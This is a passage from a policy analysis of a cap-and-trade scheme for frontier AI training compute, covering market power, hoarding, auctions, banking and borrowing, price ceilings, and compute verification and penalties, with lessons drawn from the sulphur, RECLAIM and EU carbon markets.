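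The EU's carbon market covered about 11,500 sites, and its largest participant received less than 6 per cent of the allowances in the trial phase. A market for frontier training, by contrast, would have only a handful of large buyers and sellers. Montgomery's article opens with a warning from the economist Kenneth Arrow about the extreme case of an artificial market with one buyer and one seller, where nothing forces them to compete.

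### Developers large enough to move the price

Hahn (1984), in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, studied what happens when one company can influence the price. Montero (2009), in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*, sets out the algebra. A large company that sells x allowances stops selling when

p − x × s = c

where p is the price, s is how far the price falls for each extra allowance it sells, and c is what it loses by cutting one more unit itself. In a competitive market, p equals c. A large seller holds back, which keeps the price above c. A large buyer, for which x is negative, buys too little, which keeps the price below c. The two are equal only when x is zero, so the market works properly only if the company starts with exactly the number of allowances it should end up with.

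Suppose the cap is 45 units of training compute, and one large developer and the rest of the industry would each use 30 units without it. For each, the loss from cutting one more unit is 0.1 times the number of units it has already cut.

| Large developer's first allocation | Trade | Allowance price | Its training | Everyone else's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Buys 8.3 | 0.33 | 18.3 | 26.7 |
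| 22.5 | None | 0.75 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 35 | Sells 8.3 | 1.17 | 26.7 | 18.3 |

In a competitive market, trade would bring both sides to 22.5 units in every case. If a large developer starts with 10 or 35 allowances, the same total cut costs about 31 per cent more. If there are several large developers, each needs the right allocation, and a regulator will rarely know what that is.

In an auction, every developer has to buy its allowances, so a large one would tend to bid for too few and drive the price down. This may do less harm than a large developer hoarding allowances it already owns. Montero reports a simulation of a pollution market in which companies can save allowances for later. When one large company owned the whole initial stock, it sold slowly, the starting price was 55 per cent higher than under competition, and the cost of cutting pollution rose by 28 per cent. When the large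 company owned none, the starting price fell by only about 4 per cent, because smaller companies expected it to recover and refused to sell cheaply, and costs rose by 7 per cent.

Experience with concentrated markets is limited. When the United States issued tradeable permits for chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, DuPont had 49 per cent of national production and the top two companies together had 75 per cent. According to Hahn and Stavins, there is no empirical evidence on whether these companies manipulated the permit price. In the sulphur market, four companies received 43 per cent of first-phase allowances, and a study of their decisions found no sign of manipulation.

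Developers can also hold on to allowances without trying to move the price. In the early years of the sulphur market, some power companies kept their emissions within their own allocation and did not trade. A developer that is unsure how much compute its next model will need may do the same.

### Buying allowances to block a rival

A developer may gain more by buying allowances to block a competitor than by using them. Suppose a rival plans the example run from earlier sections, which takes 33.6 million chip-hours. The rival expects to make $300 million after paying for chips, so it would pay up to $8.93 per chip-hour for allowances. Its new model would reduce an incumbent's profit by $500 million. If the incumbent buys all the allowances the rival needs at that price, it spends $300 million and is $200 million better off, even if it never uses them.

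Other developers make it harder for an incumbent to block a rival by buying up allowances. At $8.93 per chip-hour, some of them would cut their own training and sell, and the incumbent would have to buy those allowances too. If they offered 10 million chip-hours, its total bill would be $389 million and the plan would still be profitable, but at 30 million the bill would rise to $568 million and the incumbent would lose money. Blocking a rival is therefore easiest in the first months of a cap, when other developers have few ways to reduce their training. An incumbent with a large free allocation may not need to buy anything, since it can refuse to sell.

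Some developers would have other advantages. Google trains frontier models, rents out chips and designs its own. SpaceXAI competes with Anthropic and also rents it capacity at Colossus 1. A developer that rents chips to a rival may be able to guess when the rival will need allowances, and could bundle chips with allowances in an offer that others can't match. But a developer with a large cloud business loses money if hoarding leaves chips idle and pushes down rental prices.

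Montero doubts that the wish to raise rivals' costs changes permit trading much. In his numerical example, a large company that also dominates the product market trades exactly as many permits as it would without that dominance, because two opposite effects cancel out. But he also cites Kolstad and Wolak, who argue that power companies used California's market for nitrogen oxide permits to increase their control over electricity prices. The motive could be stronger in AI, where a developer can win many customers at once with a new model.

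### Rules against hoarding

Hoarding harms competition and distorts the price of allowances, but it cannot push total training above the cap. Unused allowances mean less training than the regulator planned, so a regulator that cares only about total training might not mind. However, a scheme that lets the largest developers shut out everyone else would probably not keep its political support for long.

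The simplest rule is to limit each developer's holdings to a share of the cap. With a 45-unit cap, a 30 per cent limit would be 13.5 units. The large developer in the table could then not hold 35 units, but it also could not use the 22.5 units for training that make sense for the industry as a whole. A limit on spare allowances would do less harm. A developer could hold enough to cover its recent use and any registered training runs, plus 10 per cent. If the incumbent in the blocking example needed 100 million chip-hours, it could hold 10 million more, well short of the 33.6 million it wanted to keep from its rival. The regulator would need to check that developers have the chips for the runs they register, and to count allowances held by subsidiaries or by partners under their control.

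Under a use-or-lose rule, unused allowances expire or go back to the regulator. If this happens only at the end of the year, it is too late for a rival that needed them in March. The rule can also encourage waste, because a developer that cannot find a buyer loses nothing by using its last allowances on pointless experiments. The rule would work better if developers had to offer any allowances not assigned to a training run for sale several months before they expire.

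Small companies also often lack cash, and a reserve for entrants could help them. Hahn and Stavins point out that a company can easily sell free allowances. Giving them to entrants would therefore attract companies that don't intend to train anything, and large developers might set up "entrants" of their own. The EU gave free allowances to new plants, which Hahn and Stavins count as another subsidy for production. A regulator could instead set aside 5 per cent of the cap, sell it to independent entrants at the auction price, let them pay after a year and ban resale. With a cap of 45, the reserve would be 2.25 units, more than twice what the small entrant used last year.

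Public reporting of holdings would make it harder to corner the market in secret. But it would also reveal when a developer was preparing a large run, and a few large sellers could use the figures to check that none was undercutting the others. The regulator should see every trade immediately but publish each developer's holdings only after several months. Of these measures, the limit on spare allowances looks the most useful, because it targets hoarding directly and leaves developers free to train.

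### Auctions for things that are useful only together

To train a model, a developer needs chips, power and allowances at the same time. If it buys $38 million of allowances for the example run and then cannot rent a suitable cluster, it has to resell them, perhaps at a loss. If it secures the chips first and then cannot get the allowances, it can use the chips only for inference or other work outside the cap.

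Suppose a regulator or an exchange sells a cluster with power in one auction and a block of allowances in another. Developer A wants both and would pay $110 million for the pair. Developer B wants only the cluster, for inference, and would pay $65 million. Developer C has its own chips and would pay $50 million for the allowances. If A wins the cluster for $66 million and then outbids C, it pays at least $116 million for a pair worth $110 million to it. If A drops out of the allowance auction instead, it has a $66 million cluster but no allowances to train a model on it.

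Package bidding removes this risk. A makes one bid of $110 million for the pair and pays nothing unless it wins both. In this case B and C should win, because their bids add up to $115 million. But if B bids $60 million and C bids $45 million, each hoping that the other will bid more, A wins even though it values the pair less than B and C do together. This could benefit large developers when several small ones have to combine their bids to beat them.

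Governments met a similar problem when they sold rights to use radio frequencies. A licence for one region may be worth little to a mobile phone company without licences for neighbouring regions, so some spectrum auctions accept bids for packages of licences. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) describes a plan to sell time on chips in a similar way. Auctionomics, auction designer Paul Milgrom's company, and OneChronos, which builds electronic exchanges, want to run a market in which a customer can state several acceptable combinations. The customer might prefer Nvidia's B200s but accept more hours on H100s at a lower price, or allow interruptions in return for a discount. AI agents would turn requests in ordinary language into formal bids.

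The market had not opened when Salmon wrote, and his account of its benefits relies heavily on its founders. A regulator could in principle add allowances to the packages, but the largest developers' own data centres and privately contracted chips would never come up for sale in that market. It would be simpler to auction allowances every few months and let developers resell what they don't need. A developer could then buy allowances once it knew when its chips would arrive.

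### Spending the revenue

At the illustrative price of $1.13 per chip-hour, allowances for the million chips in the previous section's tax example would raise about $8.9 billion a year, or only about $33 for each of roughly 270 million American adults.

Christoph would use auction revenue to fund auditing and evaluation in countries that lack them, as well as other safety work that benefits everyone. He also suggests that groups of countries accept each other's audits, so that developers do not have to repeat the same audit in every country.

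Plan A would give most of the money to the public. According to Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab*, its dividend would start at $45,000 for each American adult in 2032. The total would be about $12 trillion, three quarters of the $16 trillion that the scenario's robot permits would cost. Only the scenario's enormous economy could support a dividend this large. At the scale of today's industry, the money would be much better spent on inspection and evaluation.

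Growiec and colleagues point out that giving the public shares in chips and robots would spread ownership as well as income, whereas a dividend would spread only income. They also warn that a fixed payment would soon become insignificant in a fast-growing economy, and that capital owners would lobby for payments to grow more slowly than their own income.

Auction revenue would also be unstable. In the previous section's model, it falls by more than two thirds as developers adjust, and it is zero whenever the cap exceeds demand. An inspection agency that depended on this revenue could lose most of its budget while developers were still training, which is another reason to add a small tax on each chip-hour.

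A dividend could also give the voters who receive it a reason to support a tighter cap, whether or not the danger from AI justified it. With an elasticity of 1 and a rent of 1, for example, lowering the cap from 45 units to 30 would raise long-run revenue from 15 to 30.

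## Rules on saving allowances and limiting price swings

The regulator has to choose the compliance period, at the end of which it compares each developer's compute with its allowances. It also has to decide whether developers can move allowances between periods, and whether to step in when the price gets very high or very low.

Existing proposals for AI leave most of these rules open. Christoph would cap compute "within a given period" without specifying its length, and Bornstein and Bedi would issue allowances every year.

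### A training run that crosses the end of the year

Suppose allowances are valid for one calendar year, and a developer starts the 70-day example run on 20 November. It trains for 42 days before the year ends and 28 days afterwards. If it owes allowances when it uses the compute, it needs them for 20.2 million chip-hours in the first year and 13.4 million in the second. At $1.13 each, they cost $22.8 million and $15.2 million.

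If the price rises to $3 in January, the second part costs $40 million instead. By then the developer has spent about $63 million on rent and allowances, which it can't recover by stopping. It will finish the run as long as the model is worth more than the $67 million that the last 28 days will cost. Developers with half-finished runs will therefore pay very high prices, and several of them bidding at once could push the price up further.

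The developer could avoid this by renting 33,300 chips instead of 20,000 and finishing by 31 December, but only if the extra chips are available. The regulator could also sell next year's allowances early. The US sulphur dioxide programme auctioned some allowances seven years ahead.

A shorter period would make the problem more common, since a 70-day run falls in at least three calendar months. A longer period would let developers delay their cuts. If the regulator issued 135 allowances for three years instead of 45 a year, developers could keep training 60 units in each of the first two years and have only 15 left for the third. They would then have a strong reason to lobby for a looser cap.

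Overlapping periods are a neater solution. RECLAIM, the Los Angeles pollution market that Fowlie and Perloff studied, has two yearly cycles that start six months apart, and companies can use credits from either. Under this rule, the developer could cover its whole run with allowances that expire in June. Any run of up to six months could use a single set of allowances.

### How banking and borrowing change the price

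Banking means saving unused allowances for a later period, and borrowing means using a later period's allowances early. Both bring prices in different years closer together.

The table below uses the cap path from the section on setting the cap, with demand doubling every year, an elasticity of 1 and a constant rent of 1. If developers can bank allowances and foresee that the price will rise, they bank some in the first two years to use in the third. If we ignore interest, they keep banking until the price is the same in all three years.

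| Year | Cap | Price without banking | Training with banking | Price with banking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 180 | 0.33 | 122 | 0.96 |
| Second | 270 | 0.78 | 244 | 0.96 |
| Third | 405 | 1.37 | 489 | 0.96 |

Banking makes the first year more expensive, which gives developers a reason to start changing their methods before the cap tightens. It also means that each year's cap no longer limits training in that year. In the third year, developers use 21 per cent more compute than that year's cap.

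Banking doesn't help when the price is about to fall. In that earlier section's main model, with a cap of 45 units, the price fell from 1.05 to 0.61 as developers changed their methods, so no developer would have saved an allowance to use after the fall.

Borrowing does help in this case. If each of those two stages lasts a year and developers borrow 3.4 units from the second year, they use 48.4 units for training in the first year and 41.6 in the second, and the price is about 0.76 in both.

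Borrowing is risky because a developer could borrow heavily and then go bankrupt, or several developers in debt could persuade the government to forgive what they owe. A regulator could limit borrowing to a tenth of the next year's allowances and require developers to return 1.1 allowances for each one borrowed. In this example, the limit would be 4.5 units (a tenth of 45), which would be enough.

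### RECLAIM and the shortage of 2000

RECLAIM shows what can happen when companies run short of allowances before they can change their equipment. It began in the early 1990s and covered more than 350 sites that emitted nitrogen oxides, including power plants, refineries and glass factories. The regulator gave each site credits and reduced their number over time.

The first allocations were far too generous. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in *An Evaluation of the South Coast Air Quality Management District’s Regional Clean Air Incentives Market* (2002), reports that companies had 58 per cent more credits than emissions in 1994 and 40 per cent more in 1995. Credits were so cheap that many power companies cancelled their orders for pollution controls and relied on credits instead. Small companies assumed that the large ones were installing controls and would have credits to sell.

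The regulator's annual reports had warned that emissions would catch up with the supply of credits in 1998 or 1999, but most companies did not act. Then drought cut hydropower from the Northwest in the summer of 2000, and California's newly deregulated electricity market paid power plants high prices to run as much as they could. Credits for 2000 had sold for an average of $4,284 a ton in 1999. In 2000 they sold for more than $45,000, and a few trades reached $90,000.

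Installing controls takes 18 to 36 months, so companies had to order equipment for the summer of 2000 by about 1998. Many ordered it when the price jumped, but this did not reduce demand for credits until more than a year later. In the meantime some companies cut production, and several shut down temporarily because they could earn more by selling their credits. Even so, total emissions in 2000 were 20,491 tons, 19 per cent more than the year's credits allowed. Two power plants accounted for about three quarters of the excess.

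A tenfold price increase therefore did not bring emissions below the cap within the year. This is not enough to estimate the elasticity, because demand for electricity was also rising. Power plants could also pass the cost of credits on to their customers, so they had little reason to save credits.

Banking would almost certainly have left enough credits to prevent the spike in 2000. Companies left about 25,000 tons of credits unused in 1994 and 1995, more than seven times the excess in 2000. But EPA thinks that banking would have been a mistake in those years, because companies would have delayed their controls even longer and the programme might have failed altogether. It suggests that companies save money instead and buy credits when they need them. That works for a single company, but in 2000 there were not enough credits for everyone at any price.

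Both problems began with the generous allocation. For compute, the lesson is that a loose first cap and unlimited banking are a bad combination.

Developers have an advantage over the power plants because they can stop training within days without causing blackouts. But more efficient training methods may not reduce demand for allowances the way pollution controls reduced demand for credits, because developers may use the efficiency gain to build a better model.

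### The US sulphur dioxide market

The sulphur dioxide programme went much better, partly because power companies could respond quickly by switching to coal with less sulphur, which mainly required new supply contracts and modest changes to their boilers. They could also install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the exhaust gas but take much longer to build. The first phase began in 1995 and covered 263 coal-fired generating units. In 2000 the programme expanded to about 3,200 units, with a cap of 8.95 million tons a year.

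Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, cite government figures on what companies did in the first phase.

| Main response | Share of units | Share of the reduction in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Switching or blending coal | 52% | 59% |
| Installing scrubbers | About 10% | 28% |

Each unit with a scrubber contributed about two and a half times as much to the reduction as a unit that changed its coal, but changing coal was quicker and available to far more companies.

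The supply of cheap low-sulphur coal was partly luck, because railway deregulation had made it much cheaper to bring coal from Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest. This accounted for about a third of the early reductions in emissions. According to the economics magazine Choices (2005), power companies were free to use the cheaper coal because the programme counted emissions and did not prescribe equipment.

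The quick response was also easy to reverse. In 2005, damaged railway tracks interrupted coal deliveries and the price of low-sulphur coal in the Midwest tripled. Some power companies went back to dirtier coal and needed more allowances.

Banking spread the adjustment over many years. Companies knew the second phase would be stricter, so they cut emissions early and saved the spare allowances. Schmalensee and Stavins cite evidence that the timing of these cuts was close to the cheapest possible. But emissions were still 10.2 million tons in 2004, four years after the stricter cap began, and did not fall to 8.95 million until 2007.

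Banking also made the price depend on what traders expected the government to do. In 2005 EPA issued a rule that would have reduced the cap by about two thirds but let companies keep their saved allowances. The auction price rose from $273 a ton in 2004 to $703 in 2005, and the market price later passed $1,200, though hurricanes and the coal shortage also contributed. When a court struck down the rule on 11 July 2008, the price fell from $315 to $115 in a day. By 2012, after new rules had restricted trade between states, allowances sold for 56 cents.

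EPA tried to tighten the cap through a separate rule because the original law gave it no power to change the cap. A law on compute allowances should include that power from the start.

AI developers have no close equivalent of low-sulphur coal, which let power plants cut emissions without producing less electricity. Developers can quickly cut experiments or move chips to inference, but both mean less training. Sulphur dioxide emissions were also falling before the programme began, while demand for training compute is growing very fast.

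### The EU's surplus

The European Union's carbon market shows that a surplus can last for years when companies may save allowances. In the trial phase, from 2005 to 2007, companies generally could not carry allowances forward, so the price fell almost to zero once it was clear that there were too many. Companies could save allowances from 2008, and unused ones piled up after a recession reduced emissions. The price was about €5 a tonne in 2013, but it stayed above zero because companies expected the saved allowances to be useful later.

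The EU responded with the Market Stability Reserve, which has operated since 2019. According to the European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026), the reserve is meant to prevent a lasting surplus that would weaken the incentive to invest in cleaner equipment. Its formula depends on the size of the surplus, not on the price. When the surplus is between 833 million and 1,096 million allowances, the reserve takes in the amount above 833 million.

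The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes* reports that the surplus for 2025 was 1,023,494,202 allowances, so the formula removes about 190 million. Semenova's *190 million ETS allowances will be transferred to the market reserve* says this will happen between September 2026 and August 2027. It adds that an amendment to stop the EU cancelling excess allowances in the reserve had not yet taken effect. Allowances that stay in the reserve can return to the market later, whereas cancelling them tightens the cap permanently.

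The carbon price rose to about €25 in 2019 and about €80 in 2022. The reserve probably helped, but the EU also adopted stricter climate targets, and very high natural gas prices led power companies to burn more coal. The reserve has not stopped short-term swings. ESMA's *Financial firms keep EU carbon markets moving* (2026), a summary of the EU financial regulator's annual report, notes that prices fell by 29 per cent over three months in early 2026.

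A similar surplus could build up in a compute market during a chip shortage. In an earlier example, the cap was 70 units but developers could use only 60 because there were too few chips. If this lasted four years and developers could bank their unused allowances, they would have 40 saved when the chips arrived. They could then use 110 units in one year under a cap of 70.

The EU's reserve would be too slow to deal with this. It measures the surplus at the end of one year and is still adjusting auctions 20 months later, by which time demand for training compute could have more than doubled. A compute regulator would have to measure the surplus every few months and adjust the next auction.

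### Saving up for one very large run

For carbon and sulphur, it usually matters little whether a company emits a tonne this year or two years later. Timing matters much more for compute because training methods keep improving. One of the middle estimates that Cunningham and colleagues report is that efficiency triples every year. At that rate, a FLOP saved for two years would achieve as much as nine FLOPs today.

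In the cap path above, banking leaves total compute use over three years unchanged at 855 units. However, the amount of compute that first-year methods would need to match the training rises from 4,635 units to about 5,250, or 13 per cent, because developers move compute to the year when it is most effective.

Borrowing has the opposite effect. A developer that borrows one FLOP from next year gives up a FLOP that would have done as much work then as three do today. But it gets its model sooner, which leaves less time to prepare for any risks.

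Banking also lets a developer save for a single run much larger than its yearly allowances would permit. Suppose it receives allowances for 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year, enough for one example run, and uses none for two years. In the third year it can train a model with 1.44 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The same 20,000 H100s could finish this run in 210 days. The table compares ways to prevent this kind of saving, assuming the developer buys no allowances from others.

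| Rule | Largest run in the third year (FLOP) | Equivalent with first-year methods |
|---|---|---|
| No banking | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Unlimited banking | 1.44 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| Saved allowances expire after one extra year | 9.6 × 10²⁵ | 8.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Saved allowances lose two thirds of their value each year | 6.9 × 10²⁵ | 6.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Unlimited banking, but no run above 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁵ | 5.4 × 10²⁶ |

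Expiry is the easiest of these rules to administer, and one extra year is enough for a run that crosses the end of a period. But a one-year extension still lets a developer double its largest run, and like any use-it-or-lose-it rule, expiry can encourage waste.

Discounting saved allowances accounts more closely for improvements in methods. If methods improve threefold a year, a saved allowance that shrinks to a third supports the same effective compute as before. But a developer would then save allowances only if it expected their price to more than triple, so discounting removes most of the smoothing that makes banking useful. The regulator would also have to guess the rate of progress. If methods improved only 1.5-fold, a saved allowance would lose half its effective value in a year. If they improved tenfold, it would support more than three times as much effective compute as before.

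Neither rule stops a developer from buying its rivals' allowances and using them all at once. Only a limit on the compute used in each run prevents this, and it still lets developers bank allowances for several smaller runs. The limit has to count all the training that goes into a model, or a developer could divide one large run into stages. It also has to fall over time if its purpose is to limit capability. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell threefold each year, a limit of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to 2 × 10²⁵ after a year, and developers would strongly oppose that.

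A limit on each run, combined with a small amount of banking, looks like the best choice for compute. The regulator could let developers carry a tenth of their yearly allowances into the next year. This would smooth prices much less than the sulphur dioxide programme did, but larger savings would let developers control when a surge in training happens.

### Price floors and ceilings

The regulator can also limit the price directly with a price collar, which sets a floor and a ceiling. A floor is simple if the regulator auctions allowances, because it can refuse to sell below a minimum price. Suppose the cap is 70 units and developers want only 60 at a rent of 1, so allowances would otherwise be free. With a minimum price of 0.20 and an elasticity of 1, developers buy 60/1.2, or 50 allowances, and the other 20 stay unsold. The floor has the same effect as a small tax and raises 10 a year.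 If the regulator keeps the unsold allowances instead of cancelling them, it could release them later and loosen a tighter cap.

To hold a price ceiling, the regulator offers extra allowances at the ceiling price. The next table assumes the main model's cap of 45 units, a ceiling of 0.75, and a hardware stock that has not yet changed. In the last column, the regulator can offer at most 4.5 units of extra allowances, a tenth of the cap.

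| Elasticity of training demand | Price with no ceiling | Training with unlimited sales at 0.75 | Price with at most 4.5 extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 45 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 48.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 17.03 | 57 | 6.05 |

With unlimited sales, developers know the maximum allowance price, but the regulator no longer knows how much they will train. If the elasticity is 0.1, training falls by only 3 units instead of the planned 15. As in Weitzman's comparison of taxes and caps, whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how steeply harm rises as training exceeds the cap.

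A fixed price ceiling also lets training exceed the cap by more as demand grows. If demand for training rises fivefold and the elasticity is 1, developers would in the long run buy enough allowances at the ceiling price of 0.75 to train 171 units, almost four times the cap. The cap would then have no effect, and the scheme would work as a tax.

Limiting the extra allowances keeps training below 49.5 units whatever happens to demand. The price can still go above the ceiling, but in the table's worst case it is about a third of what it would otherwise be. The regulator could take the extra allowances from later years' caps, so that total use over several years stays the same. A limited reserve like this seems better for compute than unlimited sales, at least while nobody knows the elasticity.

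RECLAIM had no such arrangement ready in 2000. In May 2001 the regulator took power plants out of the main market and let them pay $7.50 per pound of excess emissions ($15,000 a ton). Some companies told EPA that sudden changes like this made planning difficult and damaged their trust in the regulator. Environmental groups suspected that companies had put off installing controls because they expected a rescue. If a regulator publishes the ceiling and the size of the reserve in advance, companies at least know how much help to expect.

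The Los Angeles regulator could also use the fees to pay for pollution cuts elsewhere. A compute regulator could pay other developers to train less, but it could not undo a dangerous model trained with the extra allowances. The limit on each run should therefore apply to those allowances too.

A price ceiling would also make it harder for a large developer to block a rival by buying up allowances, because the rival could buy from the regulator instead. But if the regulator's reserve were limited, the large developer could buy that up too. To prevent this, the regulator would have to sell reserve allowances only to developers that had registered a training run and lacked enough allowances to finish it.

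## Checking use and preventing escape from the cap

The regulator has to know which training runs are real, both to sell reserve allowances only to developers with a registered run and to enforce the cap. The cap limits only the training that the regulator can find.

### From registration to penalty

Before starting the earlier example run of 20,000 H100s for 70 days, a developer would register the chips, the data centre, the expected length of the run and the allowances it holds. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes a similar system without allowances. A developer notifies its government before training a highly capable model, and the company that supplies the chips checks the notification before granting access.

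In an allowance scheme, the supplier could also check that the developer holds enough allowances for the next four weeks, which is 13.4 million chip-hours in this example. This would make it harder for a developer to start a run it cannot cover and then ask the government for leniency halfway through.

During the run, the developer and the supplier each report chip-hours every month. The regulator compares the two reports with each other and with the data centre's electricity use. When the compliance period ends, the developer surrenders allowances for the 33.6 million chip-hours it has used, and the regulator cancels them. Auditors then visit a random sample of developers and any others whose figures do not match. A developer that surrenders too few allowances pays a penalty and must still surrender the missing ones.

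Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that rules in the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves. None of the three has an independent technical way to check those figures.

### Records a regulator could use

The last column of the table follows Ansari's ratings, which come from a review of published research. "Soon" means that a mechanism still needs engineering work but no new science.

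| Source | What a regulator can learn | What remains unknown | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' records | Customer, chip-hours and probable type of work | Use in developers' own data centres | Now |
| Chip sales records | Who bought which chips | What the chips are doing | Customs data now, a full register soon |
| Power data | Whether a site's total use fits the reports | Whether the work is training | Now, for rough checks |
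| Inspections | How many chips a site holds | What happens between visits | Now |
| On-chip location checks | Roughly where a chip is | What it is doing | Soon |
| On-chip meters | FLOP performed | Which runs owe allowances | After several years of development |

Cloud providers' records are the best place to start checking compute use. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers can work out how much compute a job used, and whether it was training or inference, mostly from data they already collect. But without access to a customer's code and data, providers cannot check what the customer trained on or which safety tests it ran.

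Software can help to separate training jobs from others. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested them against customers who try to mislead them. Even honest customers would set off many false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 large jobs are training and the software is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds, it flags 95 training jobs and 45 others. About a third of the flagged jobs are not training, so a flag should lead to an audit and not directly to a penalty.

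Many leading developers run their own data centres, so the same company would write both the supplier's report and the developer's report. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to internal use, but the regulator would still need evidence from outside the company.

Electricity meters can provide some evidence of unreported training. The example run draws 28 megawatts, or about 672,000 kilowatt-hours a day, nearly 190 times as much as Ansari reports for BLOOM, an earlier language model. If the developer reports only this run, the site should use about 47 gigawatt-hours over the 70 days. If the meter shows 60 gigawatt-hours, the extra 13 could power another 9.3 million chip-hours, worth $10.5 million in allowances at $1.13 each. The extra electricity may have an innocent use, such as inference for customers. No published study measures how often power data would wrongly suggest training.

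Chip makers know their first buyers, and fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023, so a register of new chips looks manageable. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes an international one. Resales are harder to track. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, suggests that the US government require notice whenever a controlled chip leaves the country or changes owner. Fortune (2025) reports that American investigators have hidden location trackers in some shipments, but only to build cases against suspected smugglers.

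Public information is too incomplete to replace company records. Epoch AI estimated that its data on clusters covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the total computing power of such clusters in early 2025.

Inspectors could begin work at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how they would count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. This takes a lot of staff and shows where the chips are, but not how their owner uses them.

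On-chip meters would come closest to counting FLOP directly. The H100 already has operation counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat. Purpose-built meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began in early 2027, most chips would not have them until sometime between mid-2032 and 2035. Even that may be optimistic, since some experts cited by the UN Scientific Advisory Board think hardware checks between rival states are impossible, though others expect them within two years.

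Location checks should be available sooner. A chip answers a coded message from a server whose position the regulator knows. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay in the reply limits how far the chip can be from the server. By one estimate, a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

A scheme that starts before on-chip meters are ready would therefore have to rely on chip-hours, even if its allowances are in FLOP.

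### When evasion does not pay

A developer that cares only about money will comply if

chance of detection × penalty > allowance cost saved

Suppose a developer could save $90 million by leaving some of its training out of its reports, with a 30 per cent chance of getting caught. To deter this, the total penalty for getting caught has to exceed $90 million / 0.3, or $300 million. If the developer also has to buy the $90 million of missing allowances, a fine of just over $210 million is enough.

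The chance of detection is the weakest number in this calculation because nobody has measured it for under-reported training. The nearest estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling to China. It assumes that reporters and investigators uncover between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggled computing, with a median of 25 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

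| Chance of detection | Penalty needed for a $90 million saving | Penalty needed if the allowance price doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $900 million | $1.8 billion |
| 25% | $360 million | $720 million |
| 30% | $300 million | $600 million |
| 80% | $113 million | $225 million |

A price spike weakens a fixed penalty because it increases the saving from evasion but not the cost of getting caught. At $1.13 per chip-hour, a developer that evades buying allowances for about 80 million chip-hours saves $90 million. A fixed penalty of $400 million deters this because its expected cost is $120 million. If the price doubles, the saving rises to $180 million, which exceeds the expected cost of the penalty. At $16.63, the first section's price for a very low elasticity, the saving is $1.3 billion, and the developer would gain from evasion even if it were certain to pay the $400 million.

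Price spikes are most likely in the first months of a cap, when the regulator's auditors also have the least experience. The law should therefore set the penalty as a multiple of the highest allowance price in the period. With a 30 per cent chance of detection, any multiple above 3.33 makes the expected penalty larger than the saving from evasion, whatever the price. A limited price ceiling also makes enforcement easier by holding down that saving.

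Very large fines could bankrupt small developers, and a company that cannot pay a fine has little reason to fear a bigger one. At an allowance price of $16.63, a fine of five times the allowance cost would come to $6.6 billion. A fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover, as in the EU's AI Act, can reach $300 million only for companies with turnover of at least $10 billion. For smaller companies, the threat of losing access to cloud computing may be a better deterrent.

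Better record-keeping would allow smaller fines. Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat offender can also expose its earlier shipments. If a developer keeps its records for three years and faces an independent 30 per cent chance of detection each year, the chance that auditors find the first year's evasion rises to 66 per cent. The penalty needed for that year's $90 million falls to $137 million.

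The regulator also has to separate evasion from honest mistakes, since two reasonable ways of counting the compute used in the same run can differ by a factor of 1.4. A developer that used an approved method and disclosed its data should only have to make up the shortfall. The large multiple should apply to training that a developer hid.

### Rules against leakage

Leakage can happen within a country as well as across borders. The main forms call for different rules.

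| Form of leakage | Matching rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing work among legal entities | Joint liability for the whole developer group | Partnerships with no clear owner |
| Relabelling training as uncovered work | Large jobs count as training unless the developer shows otherwise | More paperwork for honest users |
| Training abroad | A duty on the developer, a border rule on models or chips, or mutual recognition | Needs evidence from other countries |

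If each company may use 10²⁵ FLOP a year without allowances, a developer with four subsidiaries could claim 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in exemptions, enough for more than 80 per cent of the example run. Under group liability, the parent and every company it controls would share one exemption and one account. Cloud providers would have to identify the real owner of each large customer, much as banks do, and the regulator would add up each owner's use across providers. For a partnership, the law could assign the compute to whoever controls the finished model.

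Relabelling is harder to deal with because some training closely resembles inference, especially when a model generates attempts for reinforcement learning. Inference for customers leaves sales records, which auditors can compare with the number of tokens the developer says it served. Internal inference has no outside customer, so the developer would need to document its purpose. The scheme should make safety tests easy to document, or developers may run fewer of them.

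### How quickly training could move abroad

A developer can rent existing foreign chips within weeks, but building a new data centre abroad usually takes years. Leakage through renting is limited by how many chips other countries have. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI is in the United States and China.

Suppose both countries join the scheme, and the 100 units of hardware in the earlier model are their combined stock. The rest of the world has about 11 units, all used at first for inference and other uncovered work. A cap of 45 units lowers rents inside the scheme and makes foreign chips attractive for training. Inference can move from those foreign chips to hardware inside the scheme, because a distant data centre can answer most queries almost as well as a nearby one.

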